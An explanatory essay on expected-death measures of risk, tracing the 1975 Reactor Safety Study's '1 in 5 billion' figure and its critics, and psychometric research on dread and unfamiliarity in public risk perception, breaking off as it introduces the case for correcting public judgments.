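# Dread, unfamiliarity and the public's rejection of expected-death measures of risk

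## What an expected-death measure is and how a reactor study used one

An expected-death measure expresses the danger of a technology as the number of deaths it is expected to cause in an average year. It includes both frequent accidents and ones that may never happen, each weighted by its probability. Engineers and regulators use such measures to compare hazards as different as cars, dams and nuclear reactors. From the 1970s, psychologists found that the public also judges hazards by how much dread they inspire, whether people can control them and how familiar they are. Nuclear power became the standard example, with many experts considering it one of the safer technologies and much of the public considering it one of the most dangerous. More recently, people have begun to state the risk of artificial intelligence as a single number too, and the earlier disagreement offers some evidence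 of how the public might respond.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known in the field by its report number, WASH-1400, estimated one person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year. This was the best-known number in the dispute over nuclear power.

### Expected deaths and individual risk

Take every accident that a technology could cause. For each one, write p for its probability in a given year and N for the number of people it would kill. Expected deaths a year are the sum of the products:

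E = p₁N₁ + p₂N₂ + p₃N₃ + …

Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of being killed by the hazard. If the danger falls evenly on a population of M people, individual risk equals E, the expected number of deaths per year, divided by M. In its reactor study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated this risk for car accidents. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 killed somebody, which makes 50,000 deaths a year. Spread evenly over 200 million Americans, those deaths give each person a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000.

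Averages of this kind can mislead when some people face much more danger than others. For Americans as a whole, the chance of a fatal fall was 1 in 10,000 a year. But nearly three in four of those who died in falls in 1967 were 65 or older. The risk was about 1 in 1,300 for people of that age and about 1 in 33,000 for everybody younger, so the average was not accurate for either group.

A second limitation, more important for what follows, is that an expected-death figure gives the average number of deaths but not how much the number could vary. Suppose a district of one million people has a dangerous road and a dam. The road kills 5 people every year. The dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting in any year, and would drown 5,000 people if it burst. Expected deaths are 5 a year from the road and 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 a year from the dam, so each resident's individual risk is 1 in 200,000 a year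 from each. Over fifty years, though, the road will kill about 250 people, while the dam has about a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody and otherwise will kill 5,000 at once.

The Reactor Safety Study compared one death every year with 10,000 deaths once in 10,000 years. It conceded that society generally takes the single large accident harder. It suggested that people may treat any possible disaster as likely, but offered no survey to support this. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, had already proposed a limit on how probable a release of radioactivity could be, given its size. He made the limit even stricter for the largest releases because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, according to Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021).

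### How to calculate an accident that has not happened

The risk of dying in a car accident or a fall can be estimated from records of past deaths. In 1975 about 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident. The reactor study therefore had to use probabilistic risk assessment, which means calculating accident probabilities by tracing and combining chains of component and human failures. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a booklet on the study's history, summarizes the method in three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

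The main tool for the second question is the fault tree, which lets an analyst estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has seen happen. The analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as the failure of a reactor's emergency cooling, and works backwards through its possible causes. Causes are joined with an "and" if they must occur together, or with an "or" if any one of them is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency cooling fails if its pump fails (1 time in 100) or its power supply fails (1 time in 1,000). The "or" adds these chances, to about 1.1 in 100. Suppose also that the pipe carrying the normal cooling water has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in any year. The core goes without water only if the pipe breaks and the emergency cooling fails, so the chances multiply, to about 1 in 90,000 a year.

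The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If whatever breaks the pipe also cuts the power half the time, the chance in this example rises from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 2,000. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor study identified it as the most uncertain area of the analysis.

Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. The reactor study combined them with event trees, which run in the other direction. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as the broken pipe, and follows it forwards through each safety system that might work or fail. Wellock regards the combination as the study's key innovation.

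### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a number

The study began in 1972 under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Earlier accident estimates had embarrassed the agency. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC could say only that such an accident was exceedingly improbable, and it admitted that nobody knew the exact probability. A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown larger, and the AEC did not publish it.

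Wellock recounts how earlier attempts to estimate the missing probability went badly. One contractor, working from scant operating data, concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could still mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. AEC staff rejected another estimate as useless because it ranged from 1 in 100 million a year to 1 in 10 quadrillion. General Electric and the AEC staff also disagreed about the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed, which the company put at about 1 in 400 trillion and the staff at 1 in 1,000. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, wondered whether the agency dared to attempt a full study before it knew how to do one.

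The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work. Saul Levine of the AEC staff ran it from day to day. About 60 people worked on it for three years, and it cost about $4 million.

The commissioners and the engineers wanted different things from the project. Levine thought that risk assessment could make regulators better at their job. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner and a passionate supporter of nuclear power, thought it was useful for public relations. He added a section comparing the risks of reactors with those of everyday life. He also resisted any study of consequences until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities, and told a meeting in January 1973 that he would oppose the project if it showed a single death. His comparison section grew into the executive summary, which drew most of the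 later trouble.

### One in 5 billion

Congress broke up the AEC while the study was under way. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the work in January 1975 and published the final report that October. The headline table in the executive summary placed reactors beside ordinary causes of accidental death, with figures mostly from 1969. Some of its rows were these:

| Cause | Deaths in a year | One person's chance of death in a year |
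|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 55,791 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 17,827 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Drowning | 6,181 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Air travel | 1,778 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 160 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Hurricanes | 93 | 1 in 2,500,000 |
| All accidents | 111,992 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100 nuclear reactors | (left blank) | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

Rasmussen's team made the same comparison for large disasters. They expected an air crash with 100 or more deaths every 2 years, a fire on that scale every 7 years and an earthquake every 20 years. They expected an accident that deadly among 100 reactors once in 100,000 years, the same as for a meteorite strike.

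A reader can fill in the blank in the table using the main report. The authors expected prompt deaths only within 25 miles of a reactor, so they calculated individual risk by dividing expected deaths by the 15 million people who lived that close to one. Fifteen million divided by 5 billion is 0.003, so a hundred reactors would promptly kill an average of 0.003 people a year, or about one person every 330 years. Psychologists soon compared figures of this kind with the public's own estimates of reactor deaths.

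The other rows divide by the whole population of the United States. If the authors had done the same for reactors, the risk would have been roughly 1 in 50 billion by their own rounding. Their smaller denominator made reactors look more dangerous, but it was sensible because somebody living 500 miles from a plant runs almost none of this risk. The two populations are easy to confuse. One table in the main report gave expected prompt deaths as 0.04 a year, the figure one gets by multiplying the individual risk by 200 million people instead of 15 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed the figure on an errata sheet.

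The estimated death toll was low because Rasmussen's team thought only about one meltdown in 170 would promptly kill more than 10 people. They estimated that the core of any one reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years, which for 100 reactors means a 1 in 200 chance every year. The AEC had gone into the study expecting something nearer one in a million per reactor.

The worst outcome required several unlikely things to coincide. Fewer than 1 in 10 meltdowns led to the largest kind of release, the worst weather for dispersing it occurred less than a tenth of the time, and fewer than 1 in 100 possible wind directions led toward a dense population. Together, these meant that fewer than 1 in 10,000 meltdowns would produce the worst outcome. The study estimated that it would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

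Deep in its main report, the reactor study acknowledged that an average has real meaning only when it represents many repeated events, which reactor disasters were not. The study kept the average because it allowed comparison with other risks.

### What the headline left out

The 1 in 5 billion figure covered only prompt deaths. Its largest omission was cancer, since radiation that kills nobody in the first year can cause fatal cancers over the following decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in a footnote to the executive summary that its charts showed prompt deaths because nobody had figures for the delayed effects of fires, explosions and other accidents, but the headline table had no such note.

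The main report puts expected cancer deaths from 100 reactors at 0.07 a year. The authors expected this rate to persist for about 30 years after an accident, so each year of running the reactors carries about 2 expected cancer deaths, some 700 times the expected number of prompt deaths. Stating cancers as a yearly rate also made the worst case look milder. The authors wrote of 1,500 extra cancer deaths a year among 10 million people, about 17,000 of whom would die of cancer each year anyway. Over 30 years, the extra deaths come to some 45,000, compared with 3,300 prompt deaths.

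Adding the cancers would not have changed the ranking. Two expected deaths a year among 200 million Americans is a risk of about 1 in 100 million, one-fiftieth of the risk from lightning. But a reader who read only the headline would have missed nearly all of the study's expected deaths.

The study also left out sabotage because the team found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. It based its figures for 100 reactors on detailed analysis of two, at Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The team argued that this would overstate the danger, since newer plants had to meet stricter requirements.

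Notes beneath the reactor study's charts said that the number of deaths might be wrong by a factor of 4 in either direction and the probabilities by a factor of 5. For the worst hurricanes, fires and other disasters in the historical record, the true probability might be 5 times higher or 20 times lower than the estimate, which is about as precise as statistics can be about something that has happened once. The study thus claimed to know the probability of a reactor disaster that nobody had ever seen at least as well as the probability of disasters that had occurred. That was a bold claim, because competent engineers had recently differed by a factor of several hundred billion over how likely a single safety system was to fail.

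Their defence was that, for two reactor systems with enough of an operating record to check, the failure rates they predicted matched experience to within a factor of about 2. But this tested the fault trees at the level of a pump or a valve system and could not test the whole chain of events, from the first failure through every shared weakness to the weather and the evacuation.

Readers often assumed that the authors had judged the risk acceptable, but the authors stated that they had made no such judgment and that a broader segment of society should make it. Elsewhere in the main report, however, they cited research suggesting that the average person pays little attention to accidents with a yearly risk of one in a million or less. Readers who compared that figure with the estimate of 1 in 5 billion could conclude that the risk was acceptable.

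### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the calculations so hard that in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed an outside committee to review them, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short web history by Wellock for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the committee's 1978 findings. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and some of the language "incoherent". It also objected that the executive summary used "soothing tones" and passed over the uncertainty in the probabilities.

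The Commission accepted the findings. In January 1979 it withdrew its support for the executive summary and told its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment with caution. Tom Murley, a staff member, recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff".

A committee of experts discredited the summary on technical grounds, so the events do not support the idea that public fear defeated expert calculation. The committee found that Rasmussen's team had presented its probabilities with more confidence than the data supported. It did not object to calculating a reactor's risk, but it did object to how the team had done some of the calculations. It also objected that the summary placed very uncertain estimates beside well-measured risks, such as air travel, as though they were equally reliable.

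Two months after the withdrawal, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident destroyed the reactor, though little radioactivity escaped.

Rasmussen and Levine had anticipated an accident similar to Three Mile Island, which combined a small leak with human error. Regulators had concentrated on large and dramatic failures, such as the sudden rupture of a main pipe, but in the fault trees the main contributors to the risk were small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause.

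It is much less clear whether the accident also vindicated the study's totals. By the study's own estimate, the chance of a meltdown at any of up to 100 reactors in the three and a half years after publication was under 2 per cent. The melting at Three Mile Island was only partial. A single accident cannot show that an estimate was wrong, particularly one with a fivefold margin of error, but this one gave no reason to think the estimate was too high.

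Official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment, and the method came back. By 1982 Nunzio Palladino, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), considered it important for reviewing licenses, designing new reactors and deciding what to research and inspect. The agency later adopted numerical safety goals. The NRC's short history attributes the recovery partly to a change of purpose, since engineers no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could use the method to make them safer. The study was much less successful at convincing the public, as the AEC had hoped it would. Wellock records that public support for nuclear power eroded throughout the 1970s.

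## How psychologists measured dread and unfamiliarity

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out how much risk the American public would accept from a technology. He published his answer in *Science* in 1969, six years before the reactor study came out. He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, accident records already show what risks people will accept, and nobody needs to ask them. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference.

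Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list Starr's three main results. The public seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary hazards. The risk it accepted grew roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the danger from an activity twice as beneficial. People also seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. Starr attached caveats to all three results, but some later writers treated them almost as laws of behaviour.

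### What accident records could not show

The thousandfold gap came from Starr's graph of risk against benefit, which had one curve for voluntary activities and a lower one for involuntary ones. He drew the lower curve from only four points: cars, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. He had no figure for the benefit of natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily.

Otway and Cohen, who worked on a risk project for the International Atomic Energy Agency, fitted new curves to the same data. When they left out the natural hazards, the risk that people accepted from involuntary activities rose with the sixth power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify 64 times the risk. For voluntary activities the power was 1.8, so doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk. Because the two curves crossed, there was no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary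 risks. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affect what people accept, but they considered any exact ratio speculative.

Starr's estimates of benefit also depended heavily on his method. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much smaller the national economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry instead and arrived at about $100. Starr had also found that miners' accident rates rose with about the cube of their wages, but miners are paid mostly for their work and only partly for the danger. After Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, accident rates rose in direct proportion to the remainder.

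Their more basic objection, which better data could not have removed, was that accident records show how many people died but not how many anybody thought would die. Somebody who drives every day because he believes that driving is safe has not revealed that he accepts its true risk. The records also do not show why people took part. Starr noticed that more Americans travelled by car as driving became safer, and took this as a judgment about risk. But their disposable incomes roughly quadrupled over the same period, so many of them may have started travelling by car because they could now afford one.

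### The 1978 questionnaire

Doubts about Starr's assumptions led a group of psychologists to ask people directly about risk, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recall in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs published the first such study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, in 1978. Their 76 respondents came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organization, and included members' husbands. The researchers called the answers "expressed preferences", and their approach later became known as the psychometric paradigm.

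In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with few changes and described its instructions in detail. The researchers warned respondents that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", but compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety, where voters never have all the relevant information.

Respondents judged 30 activities and technologies, including forms of transport, sports, dangerous jobs, medical treatments and household goods, as well as smoking, alcohol, handguns, pesticides and nuclear power. In the first of three tasks, some respondents judged only the risks and were told to ignore the benefits. The others judged only the benefits.

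Respondents who judged risk began by sorting index cards for the 30 items from least to most risky. They gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, with no upper limit, so an item that seemed 20 times as risky got 200. The instructions were to consider the risk of dying and to count everybody the activity might kill. For electricity, this included coal miners as well as people who might electrocute themselves.

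At this stage the researchers had asked only about death and had not mentioned fear, fairness or control. A respondent who knew the death tolls and followed the instructions literally could have produced a list that matched the expected deaths.

Next, all respondents judged whether each risk was acceptable. The researchers explained that the ideal risk would be zero, but that the acceptable level is the one at which further safety is no longer worth its cost. Respondents could answer that an item was acceptable now, could be riskier, or was too risky. Those who chose "too risky" wrote how many times safer it would have to be. The researchers then divided the item's perceived risk by this number to get its acceptable risk. For example, an item with a risk rating of 60 that ought to be 3 times safer has an acceptable risk of 20.

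In 1978 about half of these judgments were that the item was too risky, and only 40 per cent were that it was acceptable. These answers count against Starr's starting assumption, because people who believed that society had already found the right balance would not have asked for so much more safety. The results gave some support to another of his claims. People accepted somewhat higher risks from the more beneficial activities, although the correlation was only 0.31 in one group and 0.42 in the other. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation.)

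Finally, respondents rated every item on nine seven-point scales. The scales asked:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily;
- whether death comes immediately or later;
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk;
- how precisely science knows it;
- whether personal skill or care can prevent death;
- whether the risk is new or old;
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers;
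- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it as a gut reaction;
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Only the dread scale measures a feeling. On the other scales, respondents report their beliefs about the hazard, and experts could in principle check several of them.

### How factor analysis turns nine scales into two

Averaging everyone's answers produces a grid with a row for each of the 30 hazards and a column for each of the nine scales. Many of the columns are correlated. For instance, if people consider a hazard involuntary, they also tend to consider it uncontrollable and poorly known. Factor analysis replaces correlated columns with a smaller number of dimensions.

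In the version that these researchers used, called principal components analysis, one first rescales each column so that all nine have the same average and the same spread. Call a hazard's rescaled ratings z₁ to z₉. A factor is a weighted sum of them:

F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

The computer calculates the weights that make the first factor account for as much of the differences among hazards as possible. It then calculates a second set of weights for a factor that is uncorrelated with the first and accounts for as much of the remaining differences as possible.

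A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variance that the factor explains. In the 2016 replication, for example, the voluntariness scale loads 0.64 on the first factor and 0.65 on the second. The squares are about 0.41 and 0.42, so together the two factors explain 83 per cent of the variance in voluntariness. The average of a factor's squared loadings over the nine scales is the share of the variance in all the ratings that the factor explains.

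In the 1978 study, the first factor explained 59 per cent of the variance and the second 21 per cent, so two numbers for each hazard preserved about four-fifths of the information in the original nine. The next table gives the loadings from both studies. I have reversed scales where necessary so that a positive loading always means more of the quality named on the left.

| Quality of the hazard | 1978, first factor | 1978, second factor | 2013 data, first factor | 2013 data, second factor |
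|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

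Researchers now usually call the first of these the unknown factor and the second the dread factor. The 1978 team called them "technological risk" and "severity" because gut-level dread loaded slightly more on the first factor than on the second, and the chance of death was the only scale that clearly belonged to the second. A clear division between what people dread and what they do not understand appeared only in later work.

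Part of the change came from rotation, a step in which the analyst turns both axes until each scale loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the other. Rotation changes what each factor seems to represent, but not the hazards' positions relative to one another or how much the two factors explain together. "Dread" and "unknown" are therefore names for a convenient way of describing the ratings, and the analysis cannot prove that two such quantities exist in people's minds.

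### What experts and laypeople meant by risk

In *Rating the risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked four groups to rate the same 30 hazards: League of Women Voters members, students, members of a community organization called the Active Club, and experts on risk. The three lay groups all rated motorcycles, cars and handguns as very risky, and vaccinations, home appliances and power mowers as fairly safe. They disagreed about nuclear power, which League members and students ranked first and the Active Club ranked eighth. The Active Club also considered pesticides and spray cans much safer than the others did.

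The experts rated nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than the lay groups did, but they rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and ordinary electric power as riskier.

To explain these differences, the psychologists collected the best available estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. Some estimates, such as those for handguns and airlines, came from counts of victims. Others, including those for nuclear power, came from calculations about accidents that nobody had observed. The experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the researchers concluded experts treated "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing. The lay ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

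When the researchers asked laypeople to estimate how many people each hazard kills per year, their answers somewhat resembled the technical estimates. But laypeople's risk ratings differed from their own estimates as well as from the technical ones, so ignorance of the death tolls does not fully explain the ratings.

For nuclear power, the most important reason seems to have been the possibility of a disaster. The researchers asked people to estimate deaths in an average year and then how many times higher the number would be in a disastrous one. Multiplying the two answers gives each person's estimate for a disastrous year. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000.

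Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein contrasted these answers with the 3,300 prompt deaths in the reactor study's worst accident. This comparison may exaggerate the gap between the public and the experts, because the same accident would also cause some 45,000 cancer deaths over the following decades. A respondent who counted those could reasonably expect more than 10,000 deaths, though an answer of 100,000 would still be about twice the study's total. More importantly, the question asked people to imagine a disastrous year, so their answers don't show how likely they thought one was.

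The researchers thought that disaster potential might explain the whole gap between perceived risk and yearly deaths for nuclear power. It could not explain much about the other hazards, because most of them cannot kill thousands of people at once. The researchers therefore also needed the nine scales. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of almost all the scales. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents considered them more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreadful.

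Experts and laypeople gave similar ratings on these scales, and both described nuclear power as dreaded and potentially catastrophic. But the experts' overall judgments of risk were unrelated to any of the nine scales, whereas the researchers could predict the judgments of League members and students almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the estimated deaths in normal and disastrous years. This suggests that the two groups mostly agreed about what nuclear power was like but disagreed about which of its features belonged in a judgment of risk.

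That prediction also included people's own estimates of deaths. The public appears to have considered deaths along with several other things, including dread.

### A larger map, and maps of other kinds

With only thirty hazards, one unusual item can strongly affect the factors, so the researchers extended the list. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) contains the best-known result, a map of 81 hazards based on ratings of 18 characteristics. In the larger studies, the researchers also asked whether people can observe the harm as it happens, whether it threatens future generations, and whether those who bear the risk also receive the benefits. The two main factors appeared again, and several studies yielded a third, which reflected how many people are exposed to a hazard.

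The factors hardly changed when Slovic and colleagues divided nuclear power into separate items such as uranium mining, reactor accidents and the transport of radioactive waste. Of the two main factors, dread better predicted laypeople's views. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier they considered it, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

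In all of these studies, the researchers chose the characteristics in advance, so respondents could not show that they cared about something that none of the scales measured. To avoid this limitation, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to judge how similar pairs of hazards were, without naming any characteristics. They used 18 hazards, including diseases and natural disasters.

The similarity judgments produced a different map. People considered homicide similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings were very different. The hazards fell into groups that Johnson and Tversky labelled violent acts, accidents, diseases, technological disasters and natural hazards. They suggested that people use such groupings when something new goes wrong. After somebody poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, people became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of foods, even though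 a poisoner could tamper with food just as easily. Similarly, fear of nuclear war might increase opposition to nuclear power.

Judgments of similarity also have problems, since people may match hazards for reasons unrelated to danger. In one study, participants considered nuclear power and other electric power quite similar, perhaps because both produce electricity. Individuals also differed in ways that a single average map does not show. One analysis separated people who saw beneficial activities as safe from people who saw the same activities as both beneficial and risky. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there was "no universal cognitive map", although they thought the factor map still predicted lay judgments well.

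### The same questions 35 years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber tested whether the original findings still held after decades of change in technology, safety and news coverage. In August 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey took about 90 minutes and paid $3. They excluded eight people who were clearly not reading the instructions, which left 75.

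Only 33 of the 75 rated risk; the others rated benefits. The sample was more varied than the Oregon group, though it also leaned left, with 52 per cent identifying as Democrats, compared with 31 per cent of Americans at the time. Because the studies were small and sampled different kinds of people, Fox-Glassman and Weber treated most comparisons between them as rough.

The order of the hazards had nonetheless changed little. The rank correlation between the 1978 and 2013 ratings was 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit, where 1 would mean an identical order. The risk ratings were much less spread out in 2013, when the highest average was 77, for handguns, compared with 250 in 1978. Nuclear power came second at 64, ahead of smoking and fire fighting at 56 each and cars at 50.

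People rated reactors as nearly 1.3 times as risky as cars. Expected deaths from cars, according to the 1975 reactor study, were tens of thousands of times higher than those from reactors. Those figures were old by 2013, but no plausible update could bring the two ratios close together.

The nine scales again reduced to two factors, which together explained 84 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A third factor would have added only 6 per cent. The dread factor explained 37 per cent, up from 21 per cent in 1978, and now included lack of control and much of involuntariness. In this respect the new results resembled the studies of the 1980s more than the original study.

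Nuclear power moved the most. In 1978 it was far from the other hazards on both factors. By 2013 it was still highest on dread but had fallen to tenth out of 30 on the unknown factor. Its individual ratings show how this happened. Respondents still considered it the newest, least controllable, least voluntary and most dreaded of the 30 hazards. But they rated scientific knowledge of its risk at 2.47 on a scale from 1 ("known precisely") to 7 ("not known"), almost the same as the average hazard at 2.40.

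If people had considered nuclear power so risky mainly because they knew little about it, its perceived risk should have fallen a long way as the technology became more familiar. It fell only from first place to second. Two small samples are not conclusive, but they suggest that dread can remain after much of the unfamiliarity has gone.

Vaccinations moved in the opposite direction and became both more dreaded and more unknown, although scientists had learned more about them in the meantime. People thought that science understood the risks of vaccines far better than recipients did, and this gap was among the larger gaps on the list. The unknown factor therefore partly measures whether people think that those who bear a risk understand it.

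### Unknown hazards seemed less risky

Popular accounts of this research often hold that people fear a hazard more if it is dreaded or unfamiliar. Fox-Glassman and Weber could confirm only half of this. They used each hazard's scores on the two factors to predict its perceived risk, and obtained this equation, in which U is the score on the unknown factor and D the score on the dread factor:

perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48U + 4.36D

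The predicted risk rises by about 4.4 with each additional point of dread, as the theory would suggest, but falls by about 4.5 with each additional point on the unknown factor. People tended to rate the hazards they considered best known as the most dangerous.

The choice of hazards probably explains much of this. The least known included food colouring, food preservatives and contraceptives, which few people expect to kill them. The well-known ones included handguns, smoking and motorcycles. The loadings support this explanation. In the 2013 data, fatality has a loading of −0.70 on the first factor, so a hazard gets a high "unknown" score partly because people think it seldom kills. A list with more hazards that were both unfamiliar and deadly might have given a different result.

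Fox-Glassman and Weber also used all nine scales as separate predictors of perceived risk. Newer hazards then had higher perceived risk, which fits the popular account. Contrary to that account, perceived risk was also higher for hazards that were more controllable or better known to those exposed. These separate effects deserve little confidence, because nine overlapping scales are too many to disentangle with only 30 hazards. In the new data, for example, newness and poor knowledge among those exposed had a correlation of 0.86, which makes their effects very hard to tell apart.

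The original 1978 study offers no better support for the idea that novelty alone makes a hazard seem riskier. Perceived risk had a correlation of only 0.05 with the newness scale and 0.08 with the voluntariness scale, while its correlations with dread and fatality were both about 0.65 in size. Novelty and voluntariness may still affect which risks people will accept, which was Starr's question, but they were poor predictors of how risky people said a hazard was.

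### Perceived risk was a poor guide to acceptable risk

The two factors explained 60 per cent of the differences in perceived risk among the 30 hazards, but only 21 per cent of those in acceptable risk. Adding perceived benefit did not improve either prediction. In 1978, however, benefit and the two factors together had successfully predicted acceptable risk.

The demand for more safety was also less closely related to perceived risk than before. In 1978, the riskier people considered a hazard, the more they wanted it made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of respondents. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from chance in a list of this length. Respondents now judged hazards acceptable as they were in two-thirds of cases.

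Some individual answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people want the largest safety improvements for the hazards they dread. This table gives the average multiple by which respondents wanted each hazard made safer. A value of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 means respondents would accept more risk.

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Times safer, people who had rated risks | Times safer, people who had rated benefits |
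|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Police work | 54 | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Cars | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 | 7.1 |

Respondents wanted cars to become 5 to 8 times safer, but nuclear power only about 2.5 times safer. The researchers' formula therefore gives an acceptable risk of around 25 for nuclear power and only about 6 to 10 for cars. If these answers are a fair guide, dread made people rate reactors as very risky but did not lead them to demand an exceptionally large improvement.

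There are good reasons to be careful with the table. It is odd that people would want skiing to be 12 times safer but handguns hardly safer at all. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of very large answers but do not remove it, and some come from only 33 people. An average close to 1 may also hide disagreement. If one person wants handguns to be ten times safer and another thinks they could be ten times riskier, the geometric mean of their answers is exactly 1, although neither is content with the current risk.

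The multiples also start from different death tolls. Dividing the 55,791 annual road deaths in the reactor study's table by 7.9 would still leave about 7,000 a year, while the study estimated about two deaths a year from 100 reactors before any improvement. Someone who asks for a smaller multiple for reactors than for cars may still be asking for reactors to cause far fewer deaths.

The replication therefore supports a narrower claim than people often take from this research. Dread predicts how risky people say a technology is, but it is much less certain that dread predicts what level of safety would satisfy them.

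### Testing the factors on one hazard at a time

The two factors describe differences among hazards after the researchers have averaged everybody's answers. Critics say this averaging makes the fit look better than it is for any individual. Another test compares different people's answers about a single hazard to see, for example, whether the people who dread a disease most also feel least able to control it.

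*Public health crisis as a stress test*, published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2026, uses three surveys of the American public to examine COVID-19, the COVID-19 vaccines, the mpox outbreak and the mpox vaccines. The researchers, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, applied factor analysis to nine measures from the psychometric tradition.

For all four hazards, five of the nine measures fell under the factor that the theory predicted. Catastrophic impact, gut-level dread and fatal consequences belonged to the dread factor, while poor knowledge among the public and among scientists belonged to the unknown factor. But for two of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. The researchers concluded that surveys should adapt their measures to the hazard being studied.

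Lack of control has always been the least settled part of the theory. It was associated mainly with the unknown factor in 1978, then with the dread factor in later studies and the 2013 data. For half of the health risks, it was separate from both factors. A survey that reports only a "dread" score may therefore fail to distinguish people who expect a catastrophe from people who mainly object to having no control over the risk.

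## The case for counting deaths and correcting the public

Some physicists, economists and lawyers think that governments should correct the public's judgments of risk instead of following them. They argue that a limited budget should go where it prevents the most deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government has $100 million to spend on safety, and that preventing one death costs $50 million for a dreaded hazard and $2 million for a less dreaded one. Spending everything on the dreaded hazard would save 2 people and spending it on the other would save 50, so following the public's dread would leave 48 more people to die.

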